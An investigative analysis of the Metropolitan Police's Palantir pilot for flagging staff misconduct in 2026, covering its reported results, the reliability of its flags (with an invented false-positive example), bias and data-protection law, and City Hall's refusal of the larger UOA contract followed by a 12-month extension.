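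The types of data fall somewhere between the two. Telling officers that the pilot uses sickness records, rosters and work phones would help wrongdoers a little, mostly by prompting them to avoid work phones. But the rest of the workforce needs this information to correct mistakes or object. The Met could have given staff a list of these types when it began loading the data, and withheld only details that would endanger a particular investigation. It could also have briefed the Federation and PCS in confidence beforehand, at some risk of a leak.

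The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard already gives public bodies a format for publishing basic information about the algorithmic tools they use. All 43 police forces in England and Wales signed up to it in 2023, but Anna Cardoso of Liberty told the London Assembly in December 2026 that very few were using it.

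## What the pilot found and how reliable its flags are: April to October 2026

In late April 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced the pilot's first results, which it divided into four categories.

| Suspected misconduct | Formal action | Prevention notices |
|---|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime, including sexual abuse of authority and fraud | Two officers arrested; two others suspended and under investigation for gross misconduct | None reported |
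| Abuse of the duty-rostering system for money or personal benefit | 98 officers being assessed for misconduct or gross misconduct | About 500 |
| Too little time in the office | 42 senior leaders, from chief inspector to chief superintendent, being assessed for misconduct | None reported |
| Undeclared Freemasonry | 12 officers under investigation for gross misconduct | 30 |

Most of these people were at an early stage of the process. In an assessment, a force decides how serious the alleged conduct would be if it were proven. Gross misconduct can lead to dismissal. The Met didn't define a "prevention notice", but it seems to be a warning. If nobody appears in the table twice, 156 people faced formal action and about 530 got only a notice.

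The Met sent the 30 Freemasonry notices for "suspected but uncorroborated" membership, so some of the recipients may not be Freemasons. A mild warning based on thin evidence may do little harm if the Met then discards it, but it would do more harm if it stayed on file and counted as a warning sign the next time someone searched the officer's records. The Met hasn't said whether it discards the notices or keeps them for use in later searches.

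In the same announcement, the Met reported its first dismissal under new national vetting rules and said it was considering 84 more cases. The pilot probably had little to do with that dismissal, because the officer had four written warnings going back to 2015 and had already been suspended for a long time.

### A week of action after months of loading

The Met identified these cases during a week-long targeted operation by professional standards staff, after spending months developing the tool. Jukes calls it "our first week of action". Staff records had been in Foundry for four months by then. Computer Weekly, citing the BBC, instead reported that the Met identified the cases "within a week of Palantir's roll-out".

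The tool may still have been quick once it was ready. Its first usable version was due on 1 April, so if the Met kept to that date, its staff had results within about three weeks. But engineers and analysts could have been collecting leads since the winter. A first search also picks up old cases that nobody had looked for, so the next week of action might produce far fewer.

It's also unclear how many of the cases the Met would have found without Palantir. The Met credited "these capabilities and technologies", which could include its older monitoring of work devices. To measure Foundry's contribution, the Met would need to know which cases its staff were already working on, and which they could have found with a spreadsheet.

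### What became of the cases

Arrests had risen to three by 15 May, according to Colbert and Osborne-Crowley. The best-documented case is James Deller, head of the volunteer Special Constabulary, whom the Met dismissed in October over intimate images on his work phone. Hits Radio reported that his conduct came to light during the week-long operation and that he would go on the College of Policing's barred list, which prevents him from working in policing again.

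Deller had an accelerated misconduct hearing, which forces use when the written evidence is already strong enough to prove gross misconduct. His case is therefore good evidence that the operation found at least one person who should not have been a police officer. Even by this faster route, his dismissal came about six months after the operation, so it isn't surprising that many of the other cases had no public outcome by October.

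The Met doesn't appear to have published how many of the 98 roster cases or the 42 attendance cases ended in a finding of misconduct. The April numbers count only the people the Met suspected, so they can't be used to work out how often it was right.

### Rule checks, device searches and predictions

The Met could have found these people in several ways, and each can go wrong for different reasons.

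A rule check compares a record with a written standard, and the attendance cases are the clearest example. If the building records are right and the calculation allows for legitimate absences, a figure showing that a senior officer was in for less than 40% of the time leaves little to infer. The roster cases probably began similarly, with a search for changes that paid an officer extra or gave them a better shift.

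A device search looks at what someone did on a work phone or computer. The Met caught Deller this way, and according to Jukes, activity on Met devices also revealed some of the undeclared associations. This evidence can be very strong when investigators can read the message or see the photograph, but it is weaker when they have to guess what the activity means. For example, an officer might look up a Masonic lodge because he belongs to it, because his father does, or because he is investigating a burglary there.

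A risk prediction uses things that aren't misconduct, such as sick leave and overtime, to estimate who might be involved in misconduct. The Met gave these patterns as a main reason for joining up its records, but it hasn't attributed any of the April cases to them. It hasn't disclosed how it identified the serious corruption cases, so the patterns may have helped there. Rule checks and device searches could account for everything else in the table.

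It isn't known what led the Met to search particular devices. If a complaint or a tip-off pointed to Deller, Foundry may only have helped to gather the evidence. If an alert based on his absences or overtime did, his case would be one successful prediction. The Met may also have searched many people's devices without suspecting anyone in particular, which would be more intrusive and would not show whether Foundry can predict misconduct. Jukes told the London Assembly in May that officers weren't under any "additional surveillance in the workplace". That claim is more plausible for a comparison of existing records than for AI analysis of work phones, unless the Met was already examining the phones just as closely.

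The methods have very little in common beyond the software. Deller's photographs prove what Deller did, but they don't make it any more likely that an officer with a lot of sick leave is corrupt. To show that its predictions work, the Met needs results from those predictions.

### When a correct record gives the wrong answer

Even rule checks can be unfair. An anonymous officer, one of about 500 people who received a prevention notice for changing their shifts, told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that one of the officer's changes was cancelling a day's annual leave, on the officer's birthday, to sit a work-related exam. The officer thought a basic investigation would have quickly established this.

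If the account is accurate, the software correctly identified that the officer had cancelled the leave but wrongly treated the change as suspicious. More accurate shift records wouldn't have helped, because the explanation was in an exam timetable or known to a supervisor, who could have given it by phone.

This is one person's account, and the officer mentioned warnings about more than one day, so the others may have been justified. But exams, childcare and court dates must explain many roster changes in a force this size. Jukes says the pilot "uncovered 7000 anomalies in our system which may indicate error or manipulation". His wording is fair, because an anomaly is only something unusual. It isn't known how many of the 7,000 concerned rosters, how many people they involved, or how many were typing errors.

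### A worked example of false positives

High sickness absence would be a poor way to identify guilty officers, as an earlier example showed. But even a far more accurate method can produce mostly false alarms. The following figures are invented and don't describe the Met's tool.

Suppose a force has 46,000 staff, and 1% of them, or 460 people, are guilty of serious misconduct. The force has a tool that flags 80% of the guilty. It also wrongly flags 5% of the innocent. That sounds like a good tool, and the results are:

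- 368 guilty people flagged (80% of 460)
- 92 guilty people missed
- 2,277 innocent people flagged (5% of 45,540)

The tool has flagged 2,645 people, and only 14% of them are guilty. It wrongly flags only 5% of innocent people, but they make up most of those flagged because they far outnumber the guilty.

The flags are still useful. A flagged employee has a 14% chance of being guilty, compared with 1% for a randomly chosen employee, so an investigator with limited time should start with the flagged group. The harm comes from treating a flag as near proof of guilt. A 14% chance might justify discreetly checking some records, but it wouldn't justify suspending someone or putting a warning on their file.

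If the tool wrongly flagged only 0.5% of innocent people, there would be 228 false flags, and most of the people it flagged would be guilty. Forces can usually get closer to that rate by raising the threshold for an alert, but then they miss more guilty people.

A second check would also help, which is the best argument for having a person review each flag. Suppose an investigator examined everyone on the original list and was exactly as accurate as the tool, but made mistakes unrelated to the tool's. About 294 guilty people and 114 innocent ones would remain, so 72% of those left would be guilty.

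It only works if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. An investigator who looks at the same absence record, knowing that the tool had flagged it, may well repeat the error. One who rings the officer's sergeant is much more likely to catch it.

The example also assumes that the force knows who is guilty, which a real force never does. If the Met investigates only the people its tool flags, it will learn how many flags were wrong but not how many guilty people the tool missed. To estimate that, it would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged people just as thoroughly. This would be uncomfortable for them and probably hard to justify legally. An easier method is to run the tool on old records, from 2022 for example, and see whether it picks out the people the force later caught. Like any study of past cases, this test would favour familiar kinds of misconduct, but it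 would be much better than nothing.

### How well can anyone predict police misconduct?

Researchers have been able to predict police misconduct to some extent, mostly using American data. In *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2024), Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig found that misconduct among Chicago officers was partly predictable, and that the predictions were not just picking out officers with busier jobs, who meet more members of the public and so attract more complaints. Officers at high risk of misconduct on duty were also at higher risk of getting into trouble off duty. The researchers saw this as a possible link between misconduct and officers' wellbeing, which gives some support to the Met's idea of looking at welfare and standards together.

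They also tested a much simpler method, counting each officer's past complaints. It predicted less well than machine learning but was cheap, and they calculated that it was well worth using to decide who should get preventive help. This weakens the Met's case for using about 90 data sources, because its complaints system, Centurion, could have provided such a count without anyone's sickness records. The Met would need to show how much each extra source improved on the count's predictions.

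The police department in Charlotte, North Carolina, had a warning system that flagged officers who crossed fixed thresholds, such as a certain number of complaints in a given period. Working with the department, Carton and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a machine learning model in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (2016). The model correctly flagged about 12% more of the officers who went on to have an adverse event and produced about 32% fewer false flags. This is a good reason to doubt simple thresholds, which the Met may be using. But the model was compared with a weak system, so many of its flags could still have been wrong.

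Even a good prediction may not prevent much misconduct. In *How many complaints against police officers can be abated by incapacitating a few "bad apples"?*, Chalfin and Kaplan (2021) used Chicago data to simulate replacing the riskiest 10% of officers with average ones. They estimated that this would have cut the use of force by only 4 to 6% over ten years, because most incidents involved officers whom nobody would have picked out beforehand.

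In *Causal peer effects in police misconduct* (2019), Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart used the Met's own data to follow about 35,000 officers and staff from 2011 to 2014 as people moved to new groups of colleagues. When the share of an officer's peers with a history of misconduct rose by 10%, the officer's own misconduct in the following year rose by nearly 8%. They weren't testing a way to flag individuals, but if misconduct spreads between colleagues, that is a reason to look for troubled teams as well as individuals.

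These studies mostly concern complaints, the use of force and recorded misconduct. An officer who sells information or sexually exploits a victim may have an excellent record, because he has a strong reason to avoid attention. A model that predicts complaints in Chicago may therefore not identify such officers in London.

The pilot's published results also leave out the kind of behaviour that prompted it. None of the four categories is racism, misogyny or excessive force, which the BBC had filmed at Charing Cross. *Watched, not led*, an article in Police Professional, argued that culture comes from everyday relationships, supervision and fairness, and isn't just a set of behaviours for an algorithm to detect. Other methods may be better at finding such behaviour. For example, a colleague can report a racist remark that left no trace in any database. Assistant Commissioner Matt Twist told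 the London Assembly in March that internal reports of misconduct had trebled, and attributed this to officers' growing confidence that the force would act, according to Open Council Network's *Police and Crime Committee* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing.

### Sickness, overtime and the missing evidence

In its April announcement, the Met said "evidence shows" that persistent absence, unusual overtime and repeated system misuse can indicate deeper problems with "wellbeing, behaviour or integrity", but it named no study. The claim is also very easy to support, because sick leave can obviously indicate a problem with someone's wellbeing, whereas the Met needed evidence about integrity.

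Some evidence links overtime to misconduct. *Sheriff's Office Overtime* (2017), by the auditor for King County, which includes Seattle, found that one extra hour of overtime a week raised a sheriff's deputy's chance of being involved in a use of force the following week by 2.7%, and the chance of an ethics violation by 3.1%. These are small relative increases, so an extra hour would raise a 1% chance of a violation to about 1.03%. The auditor treated overtime as a cause of the problem, so the finding more naturally supports reducing deputies' hours than suspecting the deputies who worked them.

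The Met may well have found a correlation in its own records, as its spokesperson suggested in February. But several things could produce one without making absence a useful warning sign. Officers under investigation often become ill from the stress, so the allegation can come before the sick leave. A badly run station could have both more sickness and more complaints. An officer who works 50% more hours than a colleague might attract 50% more complaints even if both behave the same way.

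The Met could check for these fairly easily by counting only absence before the first allegation, comparing officers within the same team, and working out complaints per hour on duty. If the link remained after these checks, it would be worth taking seriously. The Met hasn't published any such analysis.

Once the alerts are running, they could also distort later analysis. If professional standards staff look harder at people with a lot of sick leave, they'll find more misconduct among them, because almost anyone's records contain something irregular. The next analysis would then show a stronger link between sickness and misconduct, partly because of the alerts.

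### Did the Met test the tool for accuracy and fairness?

According to another AI-written summary from Open Council Network, Jukes told the London Assembly that the technology "had been tested for accuracy and fairness across different demographics". He most likely said this on 20 May, when he appeared before the committee. The site lists the remark under the 17 June meeting, but the London Assembly (2026) named only the deputy mayor and a MOPAC director as guests for that meeting.

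The remark doesn't necessarily contradict the DPIA, because the performance tests the Met hadn't planned would normally measure speed and capacity, not accuracy. The Met could also have tested the tool after the DPIA's last dated entry, on 31 March, but it would have had to do so quickly, because professional standards staff were using the tool for real in April.

The phrase "accuracy and fairness across different demographics" may instead refer to live facial recognition, which the committee also discussed on 20 May, including assessments of its accuracy, according to Open Council Network. That is how people describe tests of facial recognition, where the usual worry is that the software misidentifies people of some ethnic groups more often. An automatic summary could easily have attached the remark to the wrong technology. Until the Met publishes a test, it's safest to treat the accuracy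 of the pilot's alerts as unknown.

A proper test would be different for each method. For rule checks, the Met could fully investigate a few hundred randomly chosen alerts and count how many had an innocent explanation. For predictions, it would also need to measure how many guilty people the tool missed. The Met should then compare the rate of false alerts between groups of staff, such as men and women, or disabled and non-disabled people.

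Software can treat groups differently without using any data on ethnicity or disability. If the Met counts sick days, disabled officers will probably trigger more false alerts. An attendance rule that assumes a five-day week would also produce more false alerts for part-time staff, who are more often women.

Past misconduct records are a less obvious source of bias. At the March hearing, the committee heard that reports by Baroness Casey and Dr Shereen Daniels had suggested the Met dealt with white officers less harshly than Black or Asian ones. If the tool counts earlier cases against people, it may repeat that unequal treatment. Testing it against earlier cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the tool would look accurate whenever it agreed with the old decisions. The Met told the committee that it meant to use the data observatory to find such patterns and correct them. That depends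 on analysts checking the force's past decisions for unfairness instead of assuming they were correct.

A police force is legally expected to check its software for bias. In *Bridges*, the facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken the public sector equality duty as well as the rules on DPIAs. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software wasn't biased by race or sex. The judges found that the force hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out, but they did not find that the software was biased. They thought the manufacturer's wish to keep its training data confidential was understandable but didn't excuse the force.

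The same duty applies to the Met's pilot. The Met may have considered it in its unpublished equality impact assessment. Assembly committee members raised algorithmic bias in May and heard that the London Policing Ethics Panel was involved, but it isn't clear what the panel examined. The Home Office said in June that it doesn't monitor whether forces carry out ethical reviews.

### Who makes the decision?

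At the March hearing, Lord Bailey of Paddington worried that the software would make officers "guilty until proven innocent". The deputy mayor, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, replied that there had to be a "human feedback loop" and the pilot was meant to identify risks and provide support. The Met has also said that automation doesn't replace its staff's judgement.

This matters legally because UK law has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone. When the Met began loading staff records, Article 22 of the UK GDPR generally gave people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. It made exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorised. The 2025 Act replaced this with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow more automated decisions but require safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the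 decision and let them give their side, contest the result and have a person intervene.

The rules remain stricter for significant decisions based even partly on special category data, such as health records. An organisation can fully automate these decisions only if the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets narrow legal conditions, including a substantial public interest. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act has similar rules for criminal investigations.

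These rules don't apply to a decision made with "meaningful human involvement". Dismissals clearly meet that standard, because an officer gets a hearing, as Deller did, before people who can reject the allegation. Suspensions and formal investigations probably meet it too, if a manager looked at the evidence.

The 530 or so prevention notices are harder to judge. The number alone doesn't prove that nobody considered them properly. Ten staff could have reviewed 530 cases in a five-day week if each handled about 11 a day, spending roughly 40 minutes on each case. That is enough time to ring a supervisor, though evidently nobody did so for the officer who sat the exam. If the software produced a list and someone sent a standard warning to everyone on it, human involvement would have been minimal. Even then, the strict rules would apply only if a notice had a significant effect, for example by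 counting against an officer who applied for promotion.

A flag could also be the decision itself. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a German credit agency was making an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if the bank receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. British courts don't have to follow that ruling because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

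If professional standards staff automatically investigated everyone above a certain risk score, an officer could argue that the software had made the decision that mattered. The Met could answer that opening a file doesn't significantly affect people, because most never hear of it. That answer would be weaker for someone who lost a posting or a promotion while the file was open.

The best evidence that reviewers exercise real judgement would be how often they reject the software's flags, but the Met hasn't published that figure. In the invented force above, a careful reviewer would dismiss about six out of every seven flags. If the Met's reviewers dismiss hardly any, either its tool is far more accurate than the invented force's or they aren't checking properly.

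## City Hall's contract refusal and the release of the assessment: April to June 2026

While professional standards staff were following up the pilot's first results, the Met was asking City Hall to approve a Palantir contract about a hundred times larger than the pilot. The contract, for Unified Operational Analytics (UOA), would have cost £25.3m in 2026/27 and £24.8m in an optional second year, according to the legal news site Local Government Lawyer. The deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, refused to approve it on 21 May. Her officials at MOPAC had earlier asked for the pilot's DPIA, and the Met sent them a redacted copy on 28 April, when staff records had been in Foundry for more than four months.

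### What the Met wanted to buy

UOA would have taken over the pilot's functions and applied the same approach to criminal intelligence and investigations. In his June letter to the deputy mayor, Jukes gives examples of the time it might save. Searching for about 50 named people across 50 intelligence reports can take ten people around eight hours, and he says one person could do it in an hour with UOA. Analysing a seized phone would take two hours instead of 48.

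One person can't read in an hour what ten people read in eight hours, so the saving depends on the software rating the results red, amber or green so that the person can concentrate on the most serious. This may be a sensible way to use scarce staff, but if the software rates a real threat as green, there's a good chance nobody will look at it. Those affected would include victims and suspects as well as police officers.

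The Met would have needed to assess these risks before it used UOA, and a DPIA about its own employees couldn't have covered them. Jukes's list of the main documents that the Met sent to MOPAC doesn't include a DPIA for UOA. This wasn't a breach, because the law requires a DPIA before the processing starts, not before the contract. The only DPIA on the list was for a much smaller project with different data.

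### Choosing a supplier in ten days

The dispute was mostly about the order in which the Met acted. MOPAC's scheme of delegation required the force to get its procurement strategy approved. A procurement strategy sets out how an organisation plans to find and choose a supplier, so approving it is useful only before the supplier is chosen.

On 31 March the Met's executive committee endorsed the commercial approach for UOA and agreed to go through MOPAC's approval process "in parallel" with the purchase. The Met sent MOPAC its business case on 2 April. By 10 April it had searched Back Office Software 2, a government framework (a list of pre-approved suppliers), and the executive committee had conditionally approved a contract with the only supplier the Met found there. Because of Easter, there were about five full working days between the committee's two meetings.

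MOPAC had planned to consider the business case on 13 April, but told the Met on 10 April that it was taking the case off the agenda. Even on the Met's timeline, the force had picked its supplier before MOPAC was due to discuss the purchase.

The executive committee had also made its approval conditional on a cost of £15m to £25m. The first-year cost of £25.3m was slightly above that range, if both figures cover the same things.

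### Six weeks of questions

MOPAC then examined the proposal for nearly six weeks. Its officials met a member of the London Policing Ethics Panel, the Home Office, the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser, NHS England, Bedfordshire Police and Palantir. The Met sent the officials a 21-page assurance note on 24 April and the pilot's DPIA and equality impact assessment on 28 April.

On 29 April, the day after it received the DPIA, MOPAC sent the Met 49 more questions. The timing suggests that some were about the DPIA, but most may have been about the assurance note, which officials had had for five days and which covered costs, suppliers and public trust as well as data security. The Met sent a 16-page reply on 6 May. Neither the questions nor the answers seem to be public.

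It's also unclear how much MOPAC could learn from a redacted DPIA. If its copy resembled the one Computer Weekly later received, officials could have read that access logging was "planned but not yet in place". However, a police force would be likely to redact security weaknesses. The Met may have had good reasons to limit who saw them, but MOPAC would have needed those entries more than almost any others to judge whether the data was safe.

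On 15 May Comer-Schwartz questioned the Met at a special meeting that MOPAC had scheduled for 30 minutes. According to Jukes, she asked whether the savings were achievable, how the Met would prioritise its spending, what the alternatives were and how it would avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. He doesn't mention any questions about personal data. He left the meeting believing that the proposal would go to the mayor's delivery board on 26 May.

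### Why the deputy mayor refused

Comer-Schwartz wrote to Rowley on 21 May that she had received no "acceptable explanation" for the Met's failure to seek approval for its strategy. She called the failure "a clear and serious breach of the applicable procedural requirements" (both quoted in Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir*). MOPAC said it had "specifically emphasised" the requirement to the Met, according to Morningstar's *London mayor Sadiq Khan blocks GBP50 million Met Police deal with Palantir*.

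She also objected that the Met hadn't run a reasonable competition or market test. MOPAC said Palantir was the only supplier the force had seriously considered. She argued that, without a comparison, the Met had "not ensured, or demonstrated, value for money".

Her last objection was that the Met was unlikely to be able to afford about £25m a year without risking an "unacceptable adverse impact" on other parts of its budget. This was separate from whether the contract was good value for money.

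### The Met's reply

Jukes replied on 12 June that the Met would have preferred to argue in private, but that the phrase "clear and serious breach" might lead the public to think the force had broken the law. In his view, the two bodies simply disagreed about whether the Met had followed MOPAC's scheme of delegation.

His best point is that a MOPAC representative attended the executive committee on 31 March and, he says, didn't object to seeking approval in parallel. On 10 April the representative raised concerns about the pace, but the Met had already finished its search. If MOPAC thought the plan broke its rules, it could have saved a lot of work by saying so on 31 March.

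But the Met needed the deputy mayor's approval, and it's hard to see how an official's silence could count as that. The long list of briefings in Jukes's letter shows only that the Met kept MOPAC informed, whereas Comer-Schwartz complained that the force had chosen a supplier without permission. Jukes conceded that there was "a mismatch in expectations" and proposed changing the committee's terms of reference so that MOPAC's attendees would have to object on the spot if they saw a problem. He also wanted an independent review of the 2016 scheme of delegation.

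On competition, Jukes says the Met considered four ways of buying UOA, from a direct award with no market engagement to a full open tender. It chose a framework because this was quicker and came with ready-made contract terms on data processing, security and leaving the supplier. The Met then compared the suppliers' offerings on paper and found only one that met its requirements. He argues that the process complied with the law, and says the Met uses similar frameworks for purchases such as energy and police vehicles.

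He may be right about the law, but that would not answer the objection. A framework can let a buyer lawfully choose a supplier without asking rival suppliers for a price, but the buyer then has less evidence that the price is good. Cars are also much easier to compare on paper than systems that have to combine a police force's data.

The pilot probably influenced the result too. Jukes says the force was "ambitious in designing the requirements for UOA" because the pilot had shown what the Met could achieve. A force that has spent months working with one company's product will tend to ask for what that product does. The assessment could be "supplier-agnostic", as Jukes calls it, and still favour Palantir because of how the Met had written the requirements. Jukes instead attributes the lack of alternatives to the market, saying that few companies can quickly offer such a system with engineers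 and secure data centres in Britain. Both explanations could be true, and asking a few rivals for proposals would have been a good way to test them.

MOPAC's process was also imperfect, as it didn't take up the Met's offer of a session with the Cabinet Office, which Jukes describes as responsible for the framework. The session might have settled whether the framework was suitable, but not whether the Met had needed approval before using it.

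### Would UOA have paid for itself?

The Met projected savings of £75.5m over two years. Jukes calls the return "compelling" and says UOA would have saved about £25m after its costs. The yearly figures are less impressive.

| | Contract price | Projected savings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | £25.3m | £27.3m | £2.0m |
| Year two (optional) | £24.8m | £48.2m | £23.4m |
| Both years | £50.1m | £75.5m | £25.4m |

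Nearly all of the benefit would have come in the second year. If the first year's savings had been 8% lower than the Met expected, it would have lost money that year. Over both years, the savings could have fallen short by a third before the contract stopped paying for itself.

Jukes says that making the second year optional reduced the risk of lock-in, because the Met could test the market again after 12 months. But the Met would have had a strong financial reason to stay, since by that point it would have gained only about £2m and leaving would have meant giving up the £23.4m it expected next.

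The savings also depended on employing fewer people, since saving an hour on a search doesn't by itself reduce the wage bill. The Met had to cut 1,150 full-time posts by March 2027 to balance its budget, and expected UOA to allow about 500 of those cuts in its middle and back offices. Jukes wrote that, after the refusal, the Met would have to make those cuts in frontline services. Jaffer reported in *Warning over job losses at Met Police* that Rowley gave a higher figure of up to 700 roles.

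If the forecast was right, cuts on this scale would be a serious downside of the refusal. But the public could not check the forecast, and apparently neither could the deputy mayor, Comer-Schwartz. Hall (2026), chair of the London Assembly's police and crime committee, noted in a July letter to Comer-Schwartz that the deputy mayor had seen only the "headline areas" for possible cuts, not the data or modelling behind them.

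### Did Palantir's values play a part?

Palantir's critics object to its work for the Israeli military and for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Before the refusal, a spokesperson for Sadiq Khan had said "as a general point" that the mayor would have concerns about using public money to support firms that act "contrary to London's values". The London Assembly's *Questions over "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules* (2026) mentions this remark straight after the deputy mayor's reasons, so it is easy to read the remark as one of those reasons.

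When Khan announced the decision, he gave only the procedural reason. He told the Assembly that procurement law "prevents us from picking and choosing suppliers" and said that he was being "deliberately careful". His caution doesn't prove much about his motive. A mayor would speak only about procurement if the breach was his reason for refusing, but also if he disliked Palantir and knew that saying so could lose a court case.

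The Met's timeline is better evidence for the official explanation, because it shows that MOPAC had a real procedural complaint. MOPAC also let Palantir continue the pilot a month later, which would be odd if it had decided never to deal with the company. However, Palantir was taking legal action by then, which may have made City Hall more cautious. *Khan climbdown* (Koopman, 2026) reports that when the two sides settled the case in October, MOPAC repeated that its reasons had been governance, affordability and value for money. This adds little to what City Hall had already said, since it was part of a joint statement with Palantir.

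The published reasons for the refusal don't include data protection. Jukes presumed that MOPAC was reassured about it, but the refusal doesn't show what MOPAC thought of the DPIA.

### How the DPIA became public

Computer Weekly received the DPIA on 3 June, about five weeks after MOPAC got its copy. The magazine says it "obtained" the document but doesn't explain how. The covering email, which described the DPIA as still evolving, suggests that the Met released it officially.

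The next day, somebody in Parliament asked the Home Office whether the Met's DPO had re-approved the DPIA as the pilot grew. The Home Office replied on 11 June that it doesn't review police DPIAs and didn't hold the information. There's no evidence that the question was connected to Computer Weekly's copy.

The department would struggle to check every DPIA from 43 forces, but it had some involvement in this case. On 17 April it had discussed with MOPAC and the Met how UOA, the plan to expand the pilot's approach, would fit with the direction of police technology. It did so without having the answer to a basic question about the pilot's safeguards.

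Computer Weekly sent the Met two sets of questions. The force answered the first with a general statement about what the pilot was for and how it was improving professional standards. The second set dealt with the gaps in the DPIA, and asked about:

- the lack of a competitive tender
- the justification for sharing data that was "not essential"
- the unfinished security controls
- the risk of access by US authorities
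- what would happen to the data that Palantir held after the pilot

The magazine had also asked how the force chose Palantir. The Met declined to discuss any of this "following further conversations", and did not say who had taken part in them. It had reasons to be careful in June, because Palantir had sent MOPAC a formal warning of legal action, as Local Government Lawyer reported, and the Met was waiting for MOPAC to decide whether the pilot could continue.

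Publishing some of the answers could also have caused harm, because a list of missing security controls would help a hacker and a supplier's prices may be confidential. But the Met could have said, without helping anyone attack the system, whether Palantir would delete the records. It could also have named any other companies it had considered.

The Met doesn't have to comment when a journalist asks, but if someone requests recorded information under the Freedom of Information Act, it must normally provide the information or say which exemption applies. The requester can complain to the regulator about a refusal. A request might produce the business case or a later version of the DPIA, but not an explanation that nobody had written down.

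### Another 12 months

The Met had hoped to continue the pilot's functions as part of UOA. After the refusal, it asked MOPAC for 12 more months of the existing capability, and on 12 June it was still waiting for an answer. News of the approval came out in the week ending 26 June, the day Computer Weekly published its article. *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract* (Sheera, 2026) put the cost at £2m.

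The word "backtracks" is only partly fair, because Khan's office had refused the £50m contract but hadn't ordered the Met to end the pilot. His spokesperson said the extension would let the force "retain existing capability" while it looked for a long-term supplier. Ending the pilot in June would have taken the tool away from investigators mid-case, and the Met might have had to pay to rebuild it if Palantir won the new competition.

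But MOPAC accepted a purchase much like the one it had just criticised. The notice copied by Stotles describes a direct award to Palantir under Back Office Software 2, the framework that the Met had used for UOA. The main differences were that the new contract was far smaller, meant to be temporary, and went to MOPAC for a decision. The copy on the tender website Mercell, published on 20 July, names MOPAC as the buyer, so the body that oversees the Met was also formally Palantir's customer. Mercell classes it as a "voluntary ex ante transparency" notice, which a buyer normally publishes before signing a direct award so that other companies can object.

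It isn't clear what contract, if any, covered the pilot in the meantime. Computer Weekly's timeline ends with an extension to 30 April. Colbert and Osborne-Crowley reported one more, to 15 May, which ended four weeks before Jukes described the 12-month request as pending. The Met may have agreed another short extension without announcing it. This matters because the UK GDPR requires a binding contract whenever a processor handles personal data for a controller. Palantir's duties to protect the data may have continued while it held the records, but the public can't check this without seeing the terms.

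Police Professional reported only one condition, that the Met must run a new procurement process "open to a wide range of potential suppliers". This addressed the deputy mayor's complaint about competition. MOPAC doesn't seem to have published a decision notice for the extension, so it's unknown whether MOPAC also required the Met to update the DPIA, finish the access controls or set a date for deleting the data.

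There was a good case for all three. The senior responsible officer had accepted the pilot's risks in November, when the Met expected to delete everything in January. A further year meant that more people's records would be in Foundry for longer. Assistant Commissioner Rachel Williams said that the force would also explore "wider uses of the technology" to streamline administration and improve efficiency. If those uses involved the same staff records, the Met would have to justify another change of purpose, in addition to the one its DPO had identified in March.

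Better documentation would also have made the competition fairer. According to the DPIA, the Met had no record of how data flowed through the system and changed along the way. A rival bidder would need that information to estimate the time and cost of replacing Foundry. Palantir's engineers had been connecting the data for months and would presumably know much of it already. If MOPAC wanted a fair contest, it had a practical reason, apart from any privacy concerns, to insist that the Met create this record before inviting bids.

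Jukes had thought that a new procurement for UOA should take no more than three months. A twelve-month pilot sensibly allowed time afterwards to switch suppliers if another company won, but it also gave Palantir longer to become part of how the Met worked.

### Had any outside body assessed the DPIA?

No outside body appears to have published an assessment of the DPIA before MOPAC approved the extension. MOPAC came closest, because it had asked for the document and had eight weeks to study it. It hasn't published anything that shows whether its officials examined the DPIA carefully and got satisfactory answers in the Met's 16-page reply, or treated it as background to a decision about money.

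The London Assembly's police and crime committee was in a good position to ask for the DPIA. It questioned Jukes and Comer-Schwartz about the pilot on 20 May, and held another session with the deputy mayor on 17 June, before the news of the extension. But it had called the June session mainly to examine how the Palantir deal had come about. In her follow-up letter on 13 July, Hall asked for details of the planned cuts, the alternative ways of buying the technology and the risk of a legal challenge to work done by UOA. She didn't ask for the DPIA, even though Computer Weekly had described its gaps more than two weeks earlier.

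The ethics panel member who joined the meeting on 15 April could have raised concerns about staff privacy, but the Met didn't send MOPAC the DPIA until 28 April, and it isn't known whether the panel ever saw it. There is also no public sign that the ICO had reviewed the document by June. Computer Weekly's article was therefore probably the first detailed public examination of the DPIA, and MOPAC had already agreed to extend the pilot by a year before the article appeared.

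## The extended pilot, the regulator and other forces: July to December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's UK business, told the London Assembly's police and crime committee that the Met was running an AI pilot with his company on "integrity problems within the Met". Palantir hadn't left the force, although the headline on Jaffer's report described it as returning. In June City Hall had extended the pilot by 12 months, after refusing the much larger UOA contract.

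The pilot's scope seems to have changed little. The award notice copied by Stotles describes the purchase as continuing a capability that the Met had already piloted, which fits Mosley's description. Assistant Commissioner Rachel Williams said in June that the force would explore wider uses, but neither the notice nor Jaffer's account of the hearing mentions any. Money may be one reason. Winson reports in *Mayor of London will have text messages and emails searched* that Sir Mark Rowley told the London Policing Board the Met must scale back its technology plans for 2026/27.

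The project is now a pilot only in a loose sense. A pilot normally ends with a decision to adopt a product or drop it. The Met originally meant to finish this one within three months, but it is now due to run while the force looks for a long-term system. Professional standards staff already use the software on real cases, including the one that led to a dismissal in October.

### More entries from the DPIA

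In August the campaign group Good Law Project published *Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026), a joint investigation with Computer Weekly that quoted several more entries from the Met's DPIA. Colbert and Chowdhury don't say which version they saw, so it may be the copy that Computer Weekly received in June.

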